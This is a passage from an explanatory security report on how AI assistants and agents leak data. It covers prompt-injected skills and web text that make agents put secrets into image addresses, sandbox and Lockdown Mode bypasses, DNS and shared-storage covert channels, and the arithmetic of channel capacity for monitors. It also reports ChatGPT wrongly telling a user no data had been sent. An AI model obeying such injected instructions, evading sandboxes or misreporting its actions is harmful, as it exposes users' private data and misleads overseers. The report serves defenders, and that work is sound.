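Mail providers have since put more effort into hiding who is reading. Gmail has loaded pictures through Google's own servers since 2013 and shows them automatically unless users choose to have it ask first. Apple's Mail Privacy Protection, an option since 2021, also loads pictures through intermediate servers, but does so in the background after a message arrives, so the sender can't tell whether anyone has read it. Microsoft's traditional Outlook program for Windows takes the older approach of blocking most outside pictures until the user asks for them.

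Like link previews made on a company's servers, Google's and Apple's systems hide the reader but still pass on any private text in an image's URL. Because Apple loads images early, it could send that text before anyone opens the email. Blocking external images is much safer for messages that an AI agent writes.

### Copilot Cowork

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that carries out tasks in an employee's email, Teams chats and files, using that employee's permissions. It was in a preview programme in May 2026, when PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the messages it sends could leak documents. According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork needs the user's approval before it sends an email or posts in Teams. But PromptArmor found that messages to the user's own account didn't need approval, and that users couldn't change this.

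In the demonstration, the employee had added a skill they found online. A skill is a file of instructions for a particular kind of task, and five of the 81 lines in this one were malicious.

1. The employee asks Cowork to review their work for the week, and Cowork uses the skill.
2. Cowork finds recent files and obtains download links for them. These links work for anyone who has them, without a password.
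3. It sends the employee a Teams message containing images from the attacker's server, with the download links in the images' addresses.
4. The employee opens the message and Teams loads the images. The attacker can now use the links to download the files.

An address is too short to hold a long document, but it can hold a link to one. Limiting the length of addresses would therefore protect less than it seems to, at least when an agent can create links that work without a login.

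Microsoft's exception for messages to oneself still allows requests to outside servers, even though the recipient is safe, as with Anthropic's Slack server and its private channel. The exception is understandable, because nobody else receives these messages and approving each one would be tedious.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. The sample was small, and the researchers had written the hostile skill themselves, but the result shows that the leak didn't depend on luck. With Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model, Cowork searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents than when Microsoft's software chose the model. The employee couldn't have found the problem by checking Cowork's record of the task, which listed the Teams message but not its contents. Cowork can also run tasks on a schedule, so a weekly review could leak new files every week with nobody watching.

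PromptArmor presented this as a risk in the product's design rather than a specific bug, and published it to warn users. Microsoft doesn't appear to have responded publicly or announced a fix. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a separate flaw, in which code in a hostile skill got a file service outside Cowork's isolated environment to contact an attacker's server. Microsoft confirmed on 19 August 2026 that it had fixed that flaw, but nothing suggests that the file service fix changed how Outlook or Teams shows Cowork's messages.

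Administrators can reduce the damage by blocking downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, which stops Cowork from obtaining the links. However, this also prevents employees from printing those files or opening them in the Word and Excel apps. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) notes that Copilot can still use the contents of these files in its answers, so a manipulated agent might still put short passages into an image's address.

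The guide also recommends that companies review skills before employees use them, and forbid employees from choosing "Don't ask again" when Cowork requests approval. Reviewing skills would help here if the reviewer spotted the five hostile lines, but the approval rule wouldn't help because Cowork never asked for approval.

Microsoft is in a better position to fix this than its customers are. It could extend the approval request to messages that employees send to themselves, but most people would probably approve a summary they had just asked for. Removing outside images from everything Cowork sends would be more reliable, and a weekly summary rarely needs them.

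### OpenAI's log viewer

Many companies build assistants that connect to OpenAI's models through a software interface called an API. OpenAI logs these exchanges, and developers can read the logs on its website. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes how an answer that an application had blocked could still leak data when a developer viewed it in the logs.

PromptArmor built a mock version of a tool that banks use to check customers' identities. Its assistant combined a customer's private details with information from several sources, including web text that contained hidden instructions. The instructions caused the model to write an image whose address included the customer's data. A second model, which checked each answer before the application displayed it, blocked this one, so the user never saw the image and the data didn't leave.

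A developer would normally investigate such an alert by opening the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer. The viewer rendered answers as Markdown and loaded the image, so the developer's browser sent the customer's data to the attacker. A CSP, a filter that removed images or a plain-text chat window in the application did not prevent this, because the log viewer was a separate page that belonged to OpenAI.

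A user's complaint can also lead a developer to the log. If a filter removes an image and leaves a strange or empty answer, the user may click thumbs-down, and the company may review the conversation.

The attack resembles stored cross-site scripting, in which an outsider submits text containing a program and waits for an administrator's browser to run it. The log viewer only loaded an image and didn't run the attacker's code, so the attacker gained less control. The attacker also couldn't choose when a developer would open the log, or be sure that anyone would, which makes the attack less dependable than one that works in the chat window. But developers open logs to look for answers that seem wrong, and an answer containing an attacker's image is likely to be among them.

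PromptArmor found the same weakness in the previews that developers use to test assistants and agents on OpenAI's site. A starter application that OpenAI gave developers also lacked protection, which could spread the flaw to products outside OpenAI's control.

PromptArmor reported the flaw in the log viewer on 17 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that screens such reports for OpenAI. After four follow-ups, Bugcrowd closed the report on 4 December as "Not applicable". PromptArmor then went public, and Red Hot Cyber's *OpenAI API Logs Vulnerability Exposed* (2026) covered the disclosure on 22 January. OpenAI said it hadn't seen the original report. It confirmed the flaw, reopened the case that day and began working on a fix. PromptArmor's account still listed the fix as under way in July 2026, and neither company seems to have announced that the fix is finished.

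Other companies' log viewers may have the same weakness. roroghost17 (2026), in *fix*, changed the log page of an open-source gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's software to various AI models. The page had shown attached images as raw data, which made them hard to inspect. After the project accepted the change on 24 April, the reader's browser loaded the images. The programmer warned in the notes that logs should contain only trusted addresses, and an automated reviewer flagged that the page could now contact any outside server.

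The reviewer's suggested code would have accepted any ordinary web address, including an attacker's, although its written advice also mentioned a list of approved servers. Nobody demonstrated a leak through this gateway, and the change concerned images attached to messages, not Markdown in a model's answer. Still, the case shows how easily a change that most people would consider an improvement can make a safe log page unsafe.

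### Phone notifications

Phone notifications can also show a model's text after the conversation. None of the leaks described so far used one, and neither did any of the cases Willison listed between mid-2025 and July 2026. This is weak evidence that notifications are safe, because researchers may have studied them less than chat windows and email.

The risk probably depends on how the developer builds the notification. Phones normally show notification text without interpreting Markdown, so an image address in the text would appear as characters. But apps can attach a picture, which the phone may download from an address when the notification arrives. If the developer takes that address from a model's answer, the download could leak data while the phone is locked. Using only the app's own pictures would avoid this.

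### Showing suspicious text safely

People who review suspicious output need a tool that shows the text without fetching anything it refers to. The simplest way is to display the model's raw text, with image markup left as plain text and web addresses unclickable. The reviewer can then read the whole address, including the server and any private data in it. Deleting images would also prevent the leak, but it would hide the evidence the reviewer was looking for.

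A strict CSP is a sensible second barrier in case someone later adds Markdown to the page, as happened with the gateway's images. It is less inconvenient here than in a chat window because a log viewer rarely needs external images, so its developers can block all other servers without listing approved ones. For particularly sensitive logs, a company can follow the EFAIL team's advice about decryption and read them in a separate program with no internet access.

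Some reviewers need to see pictures, for example when an assistant answers questions about photographs. The log viewer can show copies that the application stored when users uploaded them. It shouldn't download every image address it finds in the log, because that would send the same requests from a different machine. Even if an address contains no private data, requesting it works like loading a tracking image and may tell an attacker that someone has begun to investigate.

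Reviewers also copy what they find into other programs. If a developer pastes a suspicious address into Slack, Slack's servers will normally request it, even if the log viewer was safe. Security analysts often change the start of such an address so that software doesn't recognise it as a link, or they share a screenshot instead. A system that sends alerts about flagged answers by email or chat should make the same change automatically, or leave out the answer and give its location in the safe viewer.

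## Diagrams and HTML previews run inside the application

To show a user the flow chart or working web page they asked for, an application has to run what the model wrote instead of displaying it as plain text. It may pass a few lines of text to a program that draws diagrams, or give the browser a whole page, including any scripts (programs that run inside the page).

According to OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT conversations can now include previews of HTML pages, React components (parts of interactive pages), SVG images, charts, and diagrams written in Mermaid, a text notation for drawing them. Users normally select Preview to see the result, but some blocks show it automatically. Anthropic's Claude already had a similar feature, Artifacts, when ChatGPT's Canvas editor began to display HTML. In *OpenAI Canvas gets a huge upgrade*, Willison thought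 this made Canvas and Artifacts direct competitors. Most developers of general assistants now have a commercial reason to offer a similar feature.

### Why a running page has more ways out

A Markdown image causes a request to an address visible in the model's answer. A web page can also contact a server by loading fonts, video or other pages, submitting forms, or opening new windows. Scripts can assemble an address while the page runs, so a filter that searches the model's text for outside addresses may miss it.

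A script can also send data that the model never received. Suppose a user asks for a budget calculator and types their salary into it. The salary goes into the running page, not the conversation, but a malicious script could still send it to an outside server.

Diagrams usually carry less risk because most only describe shapes and labels. However, some diagram notations can also include images from a web address. Because separate software draws the diagrams, a developer who has blocked images in Markdown may have left the same route open there.

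### A diagram that loaded a picture

*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied eight coding agents, which are assistants that can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. It found that one had a built-in Mermaid diagram renderer that could load an image from any server without asking the user for approval. The researchers withheld the products' names because vendors were still handling their reports.

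In the demonstration, a developer asked the agent to fetch the issues (bug reports and requests) from a code repository. One issue contained hidden instructions. Following these instructions, the agent read an access key from a file outside the project, which it could also do without approval. It then produced a diagram containing an image whose URL included the key. When the application drew the diagram, it sent the key to the researchers' server.

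According to the study's list of tools, this agent could search the web but had no built-in tool for opening a URL it chose, so a review of its tools would have missed this route.

Lee and colleagues suggest putting a program between the agent and the model to check each tool call against fixed rules, but this defence has the same gap. It could have stopped the agent from reading the file, but not from producing the diagram, which was part of the answer and involved no tool. They also suggest running the agent in an isolated environment with limited network access. This would block the picture only if the renderer ran there too, and a code editor may well draw diagrams in its own window instead.

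The vendor had already received another report of the flaw, and fixed it. One case in eight shows that a diagram renderer can leak data, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The researchers could observe only the external behaviour of agents that ran partly on a vendor's servers.

### Isolating a preview

Applications normally run a previewed page in a frame, a page inside another page. The developer loads the frame from a different web address and turns on the browser's sandbox, a set of restrictions on what the frame can do. The browser then treats the preview as a separate website, so the preview's scripts can't read the chat around it or the cookies that keep the user signed in.

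This protects the application from the preview, but it doesn't keep private data inside the preview. If a user asks for a status page about Project Heron, the model writes the project's name into the page, and a script in the page can send the name out without reading the chat. The developer therefore also has to restrict what the frame can contact.

ChatGPT may ask for the user's permission before a preview connects to an outside server, which has the usual weakness of approval requests.

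Even the boundary between the frame and the application isn't absolute. Chromium's *Web Platform Security guidelines*, written for people who work on the software behind Chrome, warn that such boundaries are complex to maintain and sometimes can't be enforced, and give full isolation of a frame from its parent page as an example.

### What Lockdown Mode switches off

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans on 13 February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts from 4 June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional setting for people such as executives and security teams, and as unnecessary for most users.

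OpenAI calls its limits on outgoing requests deterministic, meaning they apply the same way whatever the model writes. An attacker can't turn a disabled feature back on by rewording a hostile email. OpenAI's help page for the setting, *Lockdown Mode*, lists the current limits.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT uses only saved copies of pages, which may be out of date |
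| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Code that runs in Canvas | Users can't give it network access |
| Files | ChatGPT can't download files for data analysis, but it can use uploaded ones |
| Apps on personal accounts | ChatGPT can't use live services or make changes in apps where this conflicts with the protections |
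| Apps in managed workspaces | The administrator decides which apps and actions are available |

The browsing limit is stricter than the public-URL check. When the agent reads saved copies, a site's owner receives no request and so can't learn anything from which pages it chooses.

Lockdown Mode doesn't change memory, file uploads or the ability to share a conversation. It also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so someone who turns it on in ChatGPT and then gives Codex the same confidential files gets no extra protection there. Users with personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat.

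Apps are the hardest part for administrators. OpenAI advises them not to let even a trusted app make changes unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. For example, if ChatGPT can comment on a public support page, it can leak data in the comment without contacting an unfamiliar server.

OpenAI promised in February that browsing in Lockdown Mode would send no live requests outside its own network. On its help page, OpenAI is more cautious about the setting as a whole. It expects Lockdown Mode to reduce risk substantially but says that it "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen". The remaining risks it mentions are enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques.

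HTML previews aren't among the features that Lockdown Mode switches off. The mode's protection therefore depended partly on the sandbox around each preview.

### The way round Lockdown Mode

The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported on 5 November that the security company Check Point had found a gap in this sandbox. A preview could open a new window that was not subject to the sandbox's restrictions, and therefore not to Lockdown Mode's. An attacker could use that window to send out data from a chat.

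The hostile page could come from a crafted prompt, a shared chat or a malicious GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT that others can use). In the desktop app the leak could be zero-click, though the underlying weakness wasn't limited to that app. The attacker also controlled what the new window displayed and could, for instance, show a fake ChatGPT update to persuade the user to install malware.

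OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, about seven weeks before the public report. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* describes the fix as server-side, so users would not have had to install it.

Despite the flaw, Lockdown Mode still removes routes that researchers had used repeatedly, because it turns off live browsing and Deep Research. But people who turn on such a setting may feel safer discussing confidential matters, so a gap could expose more than it would in an ordinary chat.

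### How the shared-link flaw differed

A week earlier, the security firm Parameter had disclosed another flaw involving HTML previews. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how the firm's research team, Parameter Labs, prepared a hostile conversation and published it with ChatGPT's normal sharing feature. When another signed-in user opened the link, the team's code ran with that user's access to ChatGPT. In tests with separate accounts, the code listed the victim's conversations, read one the victim had never shared, and sent part of it to an outside server.

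| | Lockdown Mode flaw | Shared-link flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Check Point | Parameter Labs |
| What failed | Preview content could open outside the sandbox | A preview could place content in the main ChatGPT page |
| What an attacker could do | Send out chat data or show a deceptive window | Act as the user on ChatGPT's website, including reading other chats |
| What the victim had to do | Nothing further in the desktop app's zero-click case | Open a link and, in the most reliable version, click Preview |
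| Fixed in 2026 | 18 September | 26 October |

Check Point told The Hacker News that these were different vulnerabilities in the same component. Its own finding let content out of the sandbox to the outside world, whereas Parameter's gave an attacker a way into the signed-in application. Parameter's is more serious for most users because it exposed conversations unrelated to the shared one.

In Parameter's attack, the browser kept the preview isolated, as OpenAI intended. But an interactive graph in the same conversation had loaded a mathematics library into the main page. The graph and the preview were dangerous only in combination, because the library accepted messages from the preview without checking who had sent them.

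ChatGPT's content security policy (CSP) blocked part of the attack, but the researchers bypassed it through an outside domain that the policy allowed. Removing that domain wouldn't have fully fixed the problem. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) points out that an untrusted preview could still have put content into the main site.

The attacker had prepared the whole conversation in advance, so the attack didn't require prompt injection in the victim's chat, and training the model to refuse hostile instructions there would not have helped. The attacker could then extract the private data through an image request, the oldest route for such leaks (Willison, 2026, *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*).

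OpenAI gave the flaw its highest severity rating and fixed it eight days after Parameter's report. It paid a $5,000 bounty, which Willison thought a bit low for such a serious flaw. Parameter reported no use of the flaw against real users.

### Checking new features against the promise

A setting meant to limit outgoing data, such as Lockdown Mode, has to cover the whole application, including features that seem unrelated to the internet. When developers add a graph to a product with such a setting, they have to check that it draws the right curve and also whether the graph's software loads anything from outside, opens windows, or accepts messages from other frames. They have to repeat these checks when the library changes, since an update to a diagram notation may add support for pictures.

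The environment where ChatGPT runs code needs the same scrutiny. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* reported an unexpected connection from that environment to the public internet.

Developers could automatically test every type of content the viewer supports. The test would display each type with a reference to a server the company owns, and fail if that server received a request. This should catch a renderer that loads pictures, as in the *Takedown* case. It would probably miss Parameter's flaw, which appeared only when two features were in the same conversation, so testers would also need to try combinations.

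A new feature is safer if it has no network access until somebody grants it. Browsers are starting to make this easier. Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026) announced a public test of a "network sandbox" for web pages in April, partly because of the risk that AI-generated code could leak data. A website gives the browser a list of permitted address patterns. The sandbox arrives in Chrome 152, according to Chrome for Developers' *FedCM* (2026).

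With a CSP, a developer must consider each kind of content separately. West's draft specification, *Connection Allowlists*, is instead meant to limit all of a page's explicit ways of sending data out. Chromium's *Intent to Prototype* describes a planned extension that would let a page impose an allowlist on content it embeds. This would suit previews well, because a chat application could give every preview an empty allowlist.

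The new lists don't yet provide complete protection. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* noted that engineers were still extending the lists to more kinds of connection during the trial, and that the developers of WebKit, the software behind Safari, had given no opinion. The draft isn't an official web standard. An application that people use in several browsers would need other protections, and any address on the list could still belong to a relay.

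Developers can avoid running the model's code on the user's device for simple diagrams and charts by having a server with no internet access draw them and send back a picture. Users can't click or zoom into parts of the picture, but this matters little for most flow charts. A picture can't replace a working web page, so a company that handles very sensitive data may prefer to turn previews off. ChatGPT's workspace settings can already limit which kinds of code block people can preview.

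## How much information a hidden channel can carry

The CamoLeak and ZombieAgent attacks leaked data through the choice of which prepared addresses to open. None of the addresses contained private text. A defender can calculate the maximum amount of information these choices could reveal.

### Counting a choice in bits

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each further bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a choice among four options conveys up to two bits and a choice among eight up to three. In general, a choice among N options conveys at most log₂ N bits, where log₂ N is the power to which you raise 2 to get N.

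Suppose an agent can open any of 1,024 approved pages, and an attacker can see which one it opens. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, each request conveys at most 10 bits. Two requests allow 1,024 × 1,024 different sequences, or 2²⁰, and so convey at most 20 bits. With k requests there are Nᵏ sequences, which gives the general limit:

log₂(Nᵏ) = k × log₂ N

The limit holds whatever method the attacker uses, so the defender doesn't have to guess the method. The real leak will be smaller if the agent sometimes opens the wrong page. However, N has to include everything the attacker can tell apart. If the agent can also make no request, that adds one more option. If the attacker can see when each request arrives, every distinguishable time adds more. (For ChatGPT's public-URL check, N covers only the indexed pages whose visits the attacker can observe.)

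Limiting the number of requests usually works better than limiting the number of pages. A developer could halve the leak in this example by cutting the approved pages from 1,024 to 32, so that each request carries 5 bits instead of 10. Halving the number of requests has the same effect and keeps every page available.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists were studying such leaks long before the web. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without it passing that data to the program's owner. He pointed out that a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves wrong answers as evidence.

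Lampson sorted the ways out into three categories:

- Storage, such as a file that the program writes and its owner reads later.
- Legitimate channels, such as the bill for using the program, which the owner has to receive.
- Covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the speed of the whole computer.

Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too. They divide covert channels into storage channels, where one program writes something that another can read, and timing channels, where one program affects how quickly the system responds to another.

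The bill shows why it is hard to remove a channel completely. A strict format can reduce what the bill reveals to a few bits or tens of bits, but the amount charged can still carry a little information. Adding random noise doesn't remove a channel either, because a program that has any effect on the computer's speed can use methods from information theory to send a message reliably through that effect, although perhaps very slowly.

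A program that could call no other program would be safe but nearly useless, because even reading a file involves the operating system. Lampson therefore proposed that a confined program may call only programs that are trustworthy or also confined. He also proposed letting the customer decide what goes into the remaining channels. For example, the customer could work out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system could hold the program to a set speed. An image proxy that updates its copies on a fixed schedule follows the same principle.

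Enforcing this can be inefficient, since the system may have to slow programs down or generate pointless disk activity. Lampson noted that if the customer can accept a small leak, limiting the channel's capacity is more efficient. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### The prisoners' problem

Even someone who reads every message can miss information hidden in the choice of message. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) builds on the prisoners' problem, a puzzle Simmons posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells can exchange messages only through the warden's staff. The warden allows this because he can read everything and hopes to fool one of them with a forged message. The prisoners need to prove that their messages are genuine, and they also want to plan an escape without the warden noticing.

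The puzzle came from the practical problem of verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The country receiving the messages needed to know they were authentic, and the host country needed to check that they contained only the agreed information.

In Simmons's simplest example, each message has two valid encrypted forms. Both decrypt to the same correct text, so the host finds nothing wrong, but the receiver learns one extra bit from which form arrived. In the original version, the hidden bits use capacity meant to guard against forgery, so each one weakens that protection by one bit. Some digital signatures have enough unused capacity for a hidden message as long as the visible one.

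Simmons showed that, under reasonable conditions, detecting a hidden channel can be as hard as breaking the encryption. A monitor that approves an agent's requests one at a time may face a similar difficulty, because every request can be acceptable on its own. Reducing the number of choices available to the agent can work where inspection fails, because it doesn't depend on recognising the hidden message.

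### The rates the US Defense Department accepted

In 1983 the US government published criteria for evaluating secure computer systems, which the Defense Department adopted as a standard in 1985. Systems in the higher security classes had to be analyzed for covert channels, as Gligor (1993) explains in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*. The criteria include *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which gives rough limits for a channel's bandwidth, the number of bits it can carry per second.

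| Maximum bandwidth | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | High, and inappropriate in a system called secure |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
| Over 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to record use of the channel, wherever possible |

The upper figure was based on the computer terminals of the time, many of which ran at about 100 bits per second. A system could hardly be called secure if secrets could leak as fast as a terminal normally displayed text. The lower figures were a compromise, because some slow channels were so deeply built into a system's design that removing them would have cost too much, and slowing them down often slowed legitimate users too. Recording their use had little effect on performance and gave administrators a chance to detect a serious leak.

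These numbers are a poor guide to what is safe today. An access key may contain 256 bits, so a channel just under the "acceptable" limit could leak one in less than five minutes. NIST's *SC-31*, a current security control from the US standards agency, still calls for the same method, which is to search for covert storage and timing channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. But NIST doesn't include this control in its standard sets for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so organisations have to decide whether to apply it.

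### A defender's budget

A developer can use the same arithmetic to decide how much an agent should be able to leak. The table compares a short secret (a 256-bit access key), a page of text (3,000 characters at 8 bits each) and a model's weights (assumed to be a trillion at 8 bits each). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone would need them to run a copy of it. The table assumes that the agent chooses one of 1,024 pages with each request, and it bases the times on the three rates in the Defense Department guidance.

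| | Access key | Page of text | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 256 bits | 24,000 bits | 8 trillion bits |
| Requests at 10 bits each | 26 | 2,400 | 800 billion |
| Time at 100 bits per second | 3 seconds | 4 minutes | 2,500 years |
| Time at 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 250,000 years |
| Time at 1 bit in 10 seconds | 43 minutes | 3 days | 2.5 million years |

Compression could make the page several times shorter, but even if the weights were made a hundred times smaller, leaking them would still take 25 years at the fastest rate. A limit on requests can therefore protect something very large even if it is far too loose to protect a password.

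If the developer allows 20 requests per session, at most 200 bits can leak in a session, which is less than the whole key and under 1% of the page. But the agent could send the rest of the key in a second session, so the limit has to cover all sessions in which the agent can read the same secret.

The developer also has to add up the leaks from all the agents. If 10,000 copies of an agent each leaked a different part of the weights at one bit per second, leaking all the weights would take about 25 years instead of 250,000, and each copy would still meet the old standard for an acceptable channel.

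None of this helps if the agent can write its own addresses. At 8,000 bytes per address, one request could carry the whole page. The weights would need about 125 million requests, and a large service making 1,000 requests per second would send that many in a day and a half. Gligor similarly argues that there is little point in studying an operating system's covert channels if its rules already let a program release private data through normal operations. A developer should close the obvious, high-capacity routes before calculating how much the smaller ones can carry.

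### Measuring web traffic

The number of possible choices in real traffic isn't known, so a defender has to estimate how much information the traffic could contain. Many companies instead use data loss prevention software, which searches outgoing traffic for known confidential material. Borders and Prakash (2009), in *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic*, point out that this software can't recognise encrypted or disguised data. They measured the largest amount of information that could be leaving, whatever it was.

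The method discounts the predictable part of outgoing web traffic, which is most of it, and counts only what remains. Browsers repeat much of the same technical information in every request, and web standards or the server's own messages determine much of the rest. For instance, if a page lists ten pictures and the browser requests all ten, the addresses in those requests carry almost no new information.

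In the patent application *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*, Borders reports that the method discounted 98.5% of the measured bytes in real web browsing. That would leave about 15 kilobytes of possible leaks in every megabyte of outgoing traffic. Most of this would be ordinary activity, such as searches and typed text, but an administrator would have far less to investigate.

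The discount is harder to apply safely to AI agents. A browser normally loads every picture on a page, but a manipulated agent might load only some of them, depending on what it has read. Even though the server supplied the addresses, the selection would carry private information, so the administrator would have to count it using the log₂ N limit instead of treating the requests as predictable.

### Measuring domain-name lookups

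Before a computer can contact a website by name, it looks up the site's numeric address in the domain name system (DNS). If no nearby server has the address stored, the lookup usually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. The owner can therefore learn something from the lookup even if the computer never connects to the website. Companies can't easily block lookups, because almost everything on the internet depends on them.

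Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS*, developed a way to find computers that could be sending out more than a chosen amount of data through lookups. They group each day's lookups by computer and registered domain, and remove those to the organisation's own domains. Where the records allow, they also remove lookups that a local server answered from memory, since these never reach the outside. They then apply a quick upper limit to the names in each group:

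information in bytes ≤ C + (L × log₂ D) / 8

L is the number of lookups, D is the number of different names, and C is the total length of those names in bytes, which accounts for data written into the names themselves. The rest of the formula is the earlier limit for L choices among D options, divided by 8 to convert bits to bytes. The researchers make similar calculations for the type and timing of the lookups, and drop any group whose total is below the threshold.

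Ordinary file compression gives a tighter estimate for the remaining groups. Several programs compress the names, types and times separately, and the estimate is the sum of the smallest result for each. The compression is lossless, so anyone could rebuild the full list of lookups from the compressed version. There are only 2ⁿ different files of n bits, so an attacker who wants the compressed list to stay at that size can choose among at most 2ⁿ lists and send no more than n bits.

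The researchers tested the method on 230 billion lookups from networks in the United States and China, including seven and a half years of records from a US national laboratory. The method found 59 confirmed tunnels, which are connections that carry other data inside lookups. With a threshold of 4 kilobytes per day for each computer and domain, analysts at organisations with records for individual computers would have had one or two new cases a week to investigate. On one day at an industrial research laboratory, the method narrowed 45 million lookups to one domain to check.

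Simpler methods performed much worse because normal software makes strange lookups. On one day at the national laboratory, more than 76,000 lookups had names of at least 100 bytes, many of them unreadable strings from products such as backup and music software. A detector that only added up the lengths of the names produced 200 times as many alerts.

Paxson and colleagues calculate that the timing alone of one lookup per second could reveal more than 108 kilobytes per day if the receiver could measure arrival times to the millisecond. Variable network delays make those measurements less precise. In data from about 250,000 internet addresses, the typical variation over ten lookups was 32 milliseconds, so they cautiously assumed that an attacker could measure to within 10 milliseconds.

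The 4-kilobyte threshold makes stealing a large database or a model's weights through one computer and one domain impractically slow: the weights in the budget above would take about 670,000 years. But the whole page of text could get out in a day without an alert. At the industrial laboratory, lowering the threshold to 256 bytes would have increased the number of domains to investigate about 50-fold. No threshold can catch an attacker who sends one bit per day, because that takes only a single normal-looking lookup. The method also assumes that the attacker doesn't spread the data across several domains or many computers.

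### Lookups from ChatGPT's code environment

In March 2026, Check Point Research reported that ChatGPT could leak data through domain-name (DNS) lookups, the same route that Paxson's team measured in office networks. When ChatGPT runs code to analyse a file, the code runs in a container, an isolated environment that OpenAI designed to have no direct internet access. DNS lookups still worked from the container, and the researchers used them to send conversation data to an outside server.

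In one demonstration, a user gave laboratory results to a customised version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. An outside server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. ChatGPT showed no warning, and when the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, it answered no. Check Point Research explains that the model treated the container as unable to send data out, so it didn't identify the leak as a transfer.

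A narrow channel is more useful to an attacker who can get a model to choose what to send. The medical assessment was much shorter than the documents it was based on and probably more revealing. A summary of a contract or the conclusion of a financial analysis could also fit in a few hundred bytes, well below Paxson's threshold for an office network.

OpenAI had already found the underlying problem on its own and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox* describes a similar gap in Claude's code environment, where filters blocked web traffic but DNS lookups happened before the filters could act.

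A code container is easier to protect than an office full of computers. If it doesn't need to contact the internet, it doesn't need outside lookups, and the operator can resolve the few names it does need from a fixed internal list. If some outside lookups are necessary, the operator can set an alert threshold well below 4 kilobytes, because there is little normal traffic to cause false alarms.

### A service shared between accounts

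Check Point Research published its second finding, *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, on 8 September 2026. The leak it describes used no outside server. Containers belonging to different ChatGPT accounts couldn't contact each other, but they all downloaded software packages from the same internal service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that any container could attach information to an item in this service, and any other container could read it.

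That made the service a storage channel like the files in Lampson's examples. The researchers could split anything too large for one entry across several, so the channel could carry a lot of data and a limit of a few bits per request would have been irrelevant.

The attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to do this: a prompt the victim pastes in, a shared conversation, or a customised version of ChatGPT. The victim's next ordinary message made ChatGPT collect a hidden task from the shared service, carry it out with the victim's permissions, and leave the result for the attacker. In the demonstration, the result contained emails from the victim's Gmail account.

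According to medianet's German-language report *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the only visible sign of the leak was a label beside the answer, which ChatGPT recorded after it had read the data. A firewall at the edge of OpenAI's network would not have stopped the leak, because the data moved between two accounts inside the network.

OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the service out of use, and the route was already closed when Check Point finished its report. Other operators can avoid the same problem by giving each account its own copy of such a service, or by letting containers download packages without writing anything to it. Gligor describes the same kind of remedy for computer memory, where dividing a shared area between security levels removes a channel that depends on sharing. Removing the channel is better than limiting its capacity when the sharing serves no purpose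 for the user. ChatGPT's containers needed access to the same packages, but not to data written by other containers.

### When a few bits are too many

Capacity limits make more sense for channels that people need, because removing the channel would also remove its function. For example, a research agent has to choose which pages to open, and an office computer has to look up domain names. A limit also gives some protection against methods nobody has thought of, provided the defender has counted everything an outsider can observe.

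But some secrets are small enough to leak under almost any limit. Whether a medical test was positive or negative is one bit. A six-digit login code is about 20 bits, so two requests in the 1,024-page example would reveal it. If an attacker has already narrowed a customer's identity to 16 people, four more bits are enough to identify the customer.

A leaked password or access key can also give someone access to much more information than it contains, as Copilot Cowork's download links did. Defenders therefore have to consider what someone could do with the leaked bits as well as how many there are.

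Changing secrets regularly can help with the slowest channels. At one bit per day, a 256-bit key would take more than eight months to leak. If the company replaced its keys every month, an attacker would get only about 30 bits of each, which is of little use. Nobody can replace a medical test result, though, and a single request could reveal it. The only reliable way to protect a secret that small is to keep it away from any agent that can send data out, whether an outsider or the model itself would choose what to send.

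## What a monitor sees in text, tool calls and network traffic

Many useful agents need both private data and access to outside systems, so the people who run them also watch for leaks. The monitor can be a person, a fixed rule or a second model. It can check the agent's text, the tool calls the agent requests, or network traffic, but each of these methods misses some automatic fetches.

### Three places to watch

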